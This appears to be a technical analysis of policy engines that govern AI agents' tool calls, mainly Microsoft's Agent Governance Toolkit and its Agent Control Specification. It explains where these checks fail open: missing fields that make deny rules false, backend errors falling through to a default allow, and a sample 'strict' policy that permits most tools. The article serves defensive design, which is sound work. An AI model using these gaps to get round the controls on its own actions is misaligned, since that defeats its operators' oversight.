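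The draft protects deny rules more strongly than defaults. A rule in a lower folder, whatever its priority, cannot override a deny rule of the same name from a higher folder. However, if a file declares that it does not inherit, the engine ignores every policy above it. A company that depends on its top-level rules should control who may edit the files below them.

### Two clauses on failing backends

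The draft gives two instructions for a backend that fails. Section 14.3 requires the engine to skip a backend that returns an error and try the next one. If all of them return errors, the engine "MUST fall through to the default action". Section 16.1 requires a denial for unhandled exceptions, and its list of covered cases includes "Errors communicating with external backends".

It is possible to follow both. The code that connects the engine to a backend may catch a failure and return it as an error, or it may let the exception reach the engine:

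| How the failure reaches the engine | Section | Result under default allow | Result under default deny |
|---|---|---|---|
| As a result marked with an error | 14.3 | **Allow** | Deny |
| As an unhandled exception | 16.1 | Deny | Deny |

On this reading, the same timeout could allow an action in one implementation and deny it in another, depending on how the programmer handled the exception. The reading also fits poorly with the April decision, which lists backend timeouts as a reason to deny. Setting the default to deny removes the problem, because the action is then denied either way.

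Microsoft has since started to replace this engine. According to its announcement, Microsoft will base the next version of the toolkit on the Agent Control Specification (ACS), which evaluates policies at eight points in an agent's work, including before and after each tool call. Microsoft's *Agent Control Specification* states that runtime errors return a denial. A failure in the software that runs the policy also leads to a denial. The new design binds one policy to each point and has no sequence of backends to fall through. ACS therefore resolves the conflict in favour of section 16. It was still a public preview in mid-2026, so sites on the older engine have to rely on the default action.

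### ACS and policies that allow by default

ACS also treats some missing data as an error. Its configuration file, the manifest, specifies where to find the tool's name in the data the agent's software supplies. In Microsoft's *Tutorial 55*, the reader points the manifest at a path that does not exist, and ACS denies the call. Under the May draft, a rule about a missing tool name would have returned false.

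This protection doesn't cover the policy's own rules, which Rego evaluates without ACS. The tutorial's Rego policy for an email tool begins by making "allow" the default verdict, then denies messages to recipients at one external domain. If the recipient field were missing, the deny rule would be undefined and the default would allow the call. The policy also allows messages to every other external domain, though the rule's error message refers to external recipients in general.

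It is reasonable to keep a tutorial short, but people copy tutorials. A safer version would deny by default and allow messages only to the company's own domain, so it would refuse a message with a missing recipient or an unfamiliar domain.

In the May draft, an empty list of allowed tools lets the agent use any tool, and the alpha release of the AGT package for version 5.0 keeps this older default for existing policies. The package is stricter in other respects. It denies the action if a budget counter is malformed or a request for human approval times out. It also refuses to load a set of merged rules that is not attached to any point in the agent's work, so authors find out about rules that would never have run.

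### A strict policy that allows most tools

Microsoft's *Tutorial 01*, a guide to the older engine, includes a sample policy for production use called "strict". It sets the default to deny. Two of its rules block the tools `execute_code` and `run_shell`, and others limit tokens and tool calls and refuse actions with a low confidence score. A final rule with lower priority applies the action "audit" to any tool call with a non-empty tool name.

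Audit means that the engine permits the action and logs it. Since the first matching rule decides, the documented outcomes for a call that stays within the numerical limits are:

| Tool | Rule that decides | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| `execute_code` | Block code execution | Deny |
| `run_shell` | Block shell access | Deny |
| Any other named tool | Audit all tool calls | **Allow and log** |
| No tool name | None | Deny by default |

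The default applies only to actions without a tool name. The policy allows any other action that its deny rules do not block. A reviewer who sees "deny" under the defaults could wrongly conclude that the policy blocks these actions too.

The May draft requires an audit entry for every decision, so the audit rule is not needed for logging. Replacing that rule with one that allows a list of approved tools would make the default take effect. Elsewhere, the tutorial has such a rule, which allows searching the web, reading files and summarising.

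The same tutorial shows how easily a rule can end up without the data it needs. When the toolkit runs inside Microsoft's Agent Framework, one component checks each incoming message against the YAML rules. It passes them the agent, the message, a timestamp, a streaming setting and a message count, but no tool name. A rule that blocks a tool by name would therefore evaluate to false here, without an error. A separate component checks tool calls against its own lists of allowed and denied tools, so an author who wants to block a tool has to add it to the denied list.

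If someone loaded the strict sample into the message check, none of its rules would have the field they need, so the default would deny every message and the mistake would be obvious at once. If the default were set to allow, every message would pass.

### Settings that lead to a denial

For the engine in the May draft, an author who wants unmatched actions refused has to change several defaults:

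| Setting | Effect if left alone | Safer setting |
|---|---|---|
| Default action | Allows when no rule matches | Deny, written out in every policy file |
| Allowed tools | An empty list permits all tools | A list of approved tools |
| Fields that rules depend on | A missing field makes the condition false | Refuse actions that lack them before evaluation |
| Audit log | Records a null rule when the default applied | An alert for allowed actions with a null rule |

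Required fields are the hardest to enforce. None of the draft's nine operators can detect a missing field, because even "not equal" is false when the field is absent. A condition also covers only one field, so a single rule cannot require two things.

Suppose an agent may use approved tools only when its confidence score is at least 0.95. A policy author might write a deny rule for lower scores, followed by an allow rule for the approved tools. If the score is missing, the deny rule's condition is false and the allow rule permits the call. Default deny does not block the call, because it applies only when no rule matches.

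The adapter, the code that connects the agent to the engine, can solve this by rejecting any action that lacks a score. Alternatively, the policy author can move the whole condition to a Rego or Cedar backend, which can allow a call only if the tool is approved and the score is present and high enough. The author then has to remove the YAML allow rule, because the engine queries a backend only when no YAML rule matches.

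The adapter supplies all the data that the rules test, so the rules are only as reliable as the adapter. For high-security systems, Microsoft recommends running the policy engine outside the agent's process or signing the data.

### Logs that identify a non-match

An audit entry in the May draft contains the name of the matching rule, or null if no rule matched. If an action was allowed with a null rule and the entry names no backend, the action passed only because of the default. An operator can count these entries to see how much of the agent's work no rule covers.

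The sample policy's audit rule would make this count inaccurate. It matches every named tool that no other rule matches, so the log shows a rule name even for actions that nobody specifically approved. Separate allow rules with descriptive names distinguish the approved actions from the rest.

Even a good log does not flag a rule that was false because a field was missing. But the entry includes a copy of the data at the time of the decision, so an operator can search for entries that lack a field the rules depend on.

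Agent Governance Toolkit's *Agent Control Specification (ACS)* makes failures easier to find but makes it harder to investigate cases where no rule matched. It gives runtime failures a reason code with a reserved prefix, and failed policies produce their own type of event. The events leave out tool arguments to protect personal data, so operators cannot use the events to check for missing fields. A policy can attach its own reason code to each verdict. The allow verdict in the email tutorial has none, so a message that a rule had examined would look the same as one that no rule recognised. Giving the default verdict its own code, such as "no_rule_matched", would distinguish them.

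### The case for allowing by default

Default allow makes a policy engine much easier to introduce. Microsoft designed the toolkit so that teams can add it to existing agents without rewriting them and can start with the policy engine alone. An engine that allows by default changes nothing when first installed, and the team can then block the most dangerous tools first and add rules as it learns what its agents do. If the engine denied by default, every agent would stop until someone had listed all its tools, and some teams would probably remove the engine instead.

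Microsoft's tutorial also recommends default allow with firm deny rules, combined with a strategy in which any matching deny rule overrides all allow rules. It calls this the safest choice for most businesses. The strategy settles conflicts between rules safely, but a deny rule works only if it matches, so it offers no protection against missing data or a tool that nobody thought to block.

The usual objection to default deny is also weaker for tools than for text, because an agent's operator chose its tools and can list them. If a tool server later adds a function, default deny keeps the agent from using it until someone approves it, whereas default allow makes it available immediately.

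The arguments of a tool call are more like ordinary text, so it makes sense to deny unknown tools by default and to search the arguments of approved ones for specific forbidden content. The older engine already supports this. Once its list of allowed tools has an entry, it refuses any tool not on the list, then searches the arguments of listed tools for blocked patterns.

A team can also use default allow temporarily. It could log every tool call for a few weeks, make a list of approved tools from the log, and then switch the default to deny. Legitimate but rarely used tools, such as one for year-end accounts, would be missing from the list, and someone would have to add them after the first refusal.

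### An integration that denies by default

Strands Agents' *Agent Governance Toolkit* describes a package that connects Microsoft's toolkit to Strands Agents, a framework for building agents. The package uses the opposite default and denies any call that no policy matches. It checks deny policies first, then policies that redirect the agent with advice, and then allow policies.

Blocking by default makes limits simpler to write. In one example, a policy allows the agent to send email until it has made five email calls. The policy then stops matching, and the default blocks further messages without a separate deny rule.

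The package's documentation describes its default as "No match = deny (fail-closed)", applying a term for error handling to the case where no rule matches. Errors have a separate setting, with the options "throw", "proceed" and "deny". The initial value, "throw", leaves the outcome to whatever code receives the error. With "proceed", an agent would refuse unknown tools but continue when the check itself fails. An operator who wants denial in both cases has to choose "deny".
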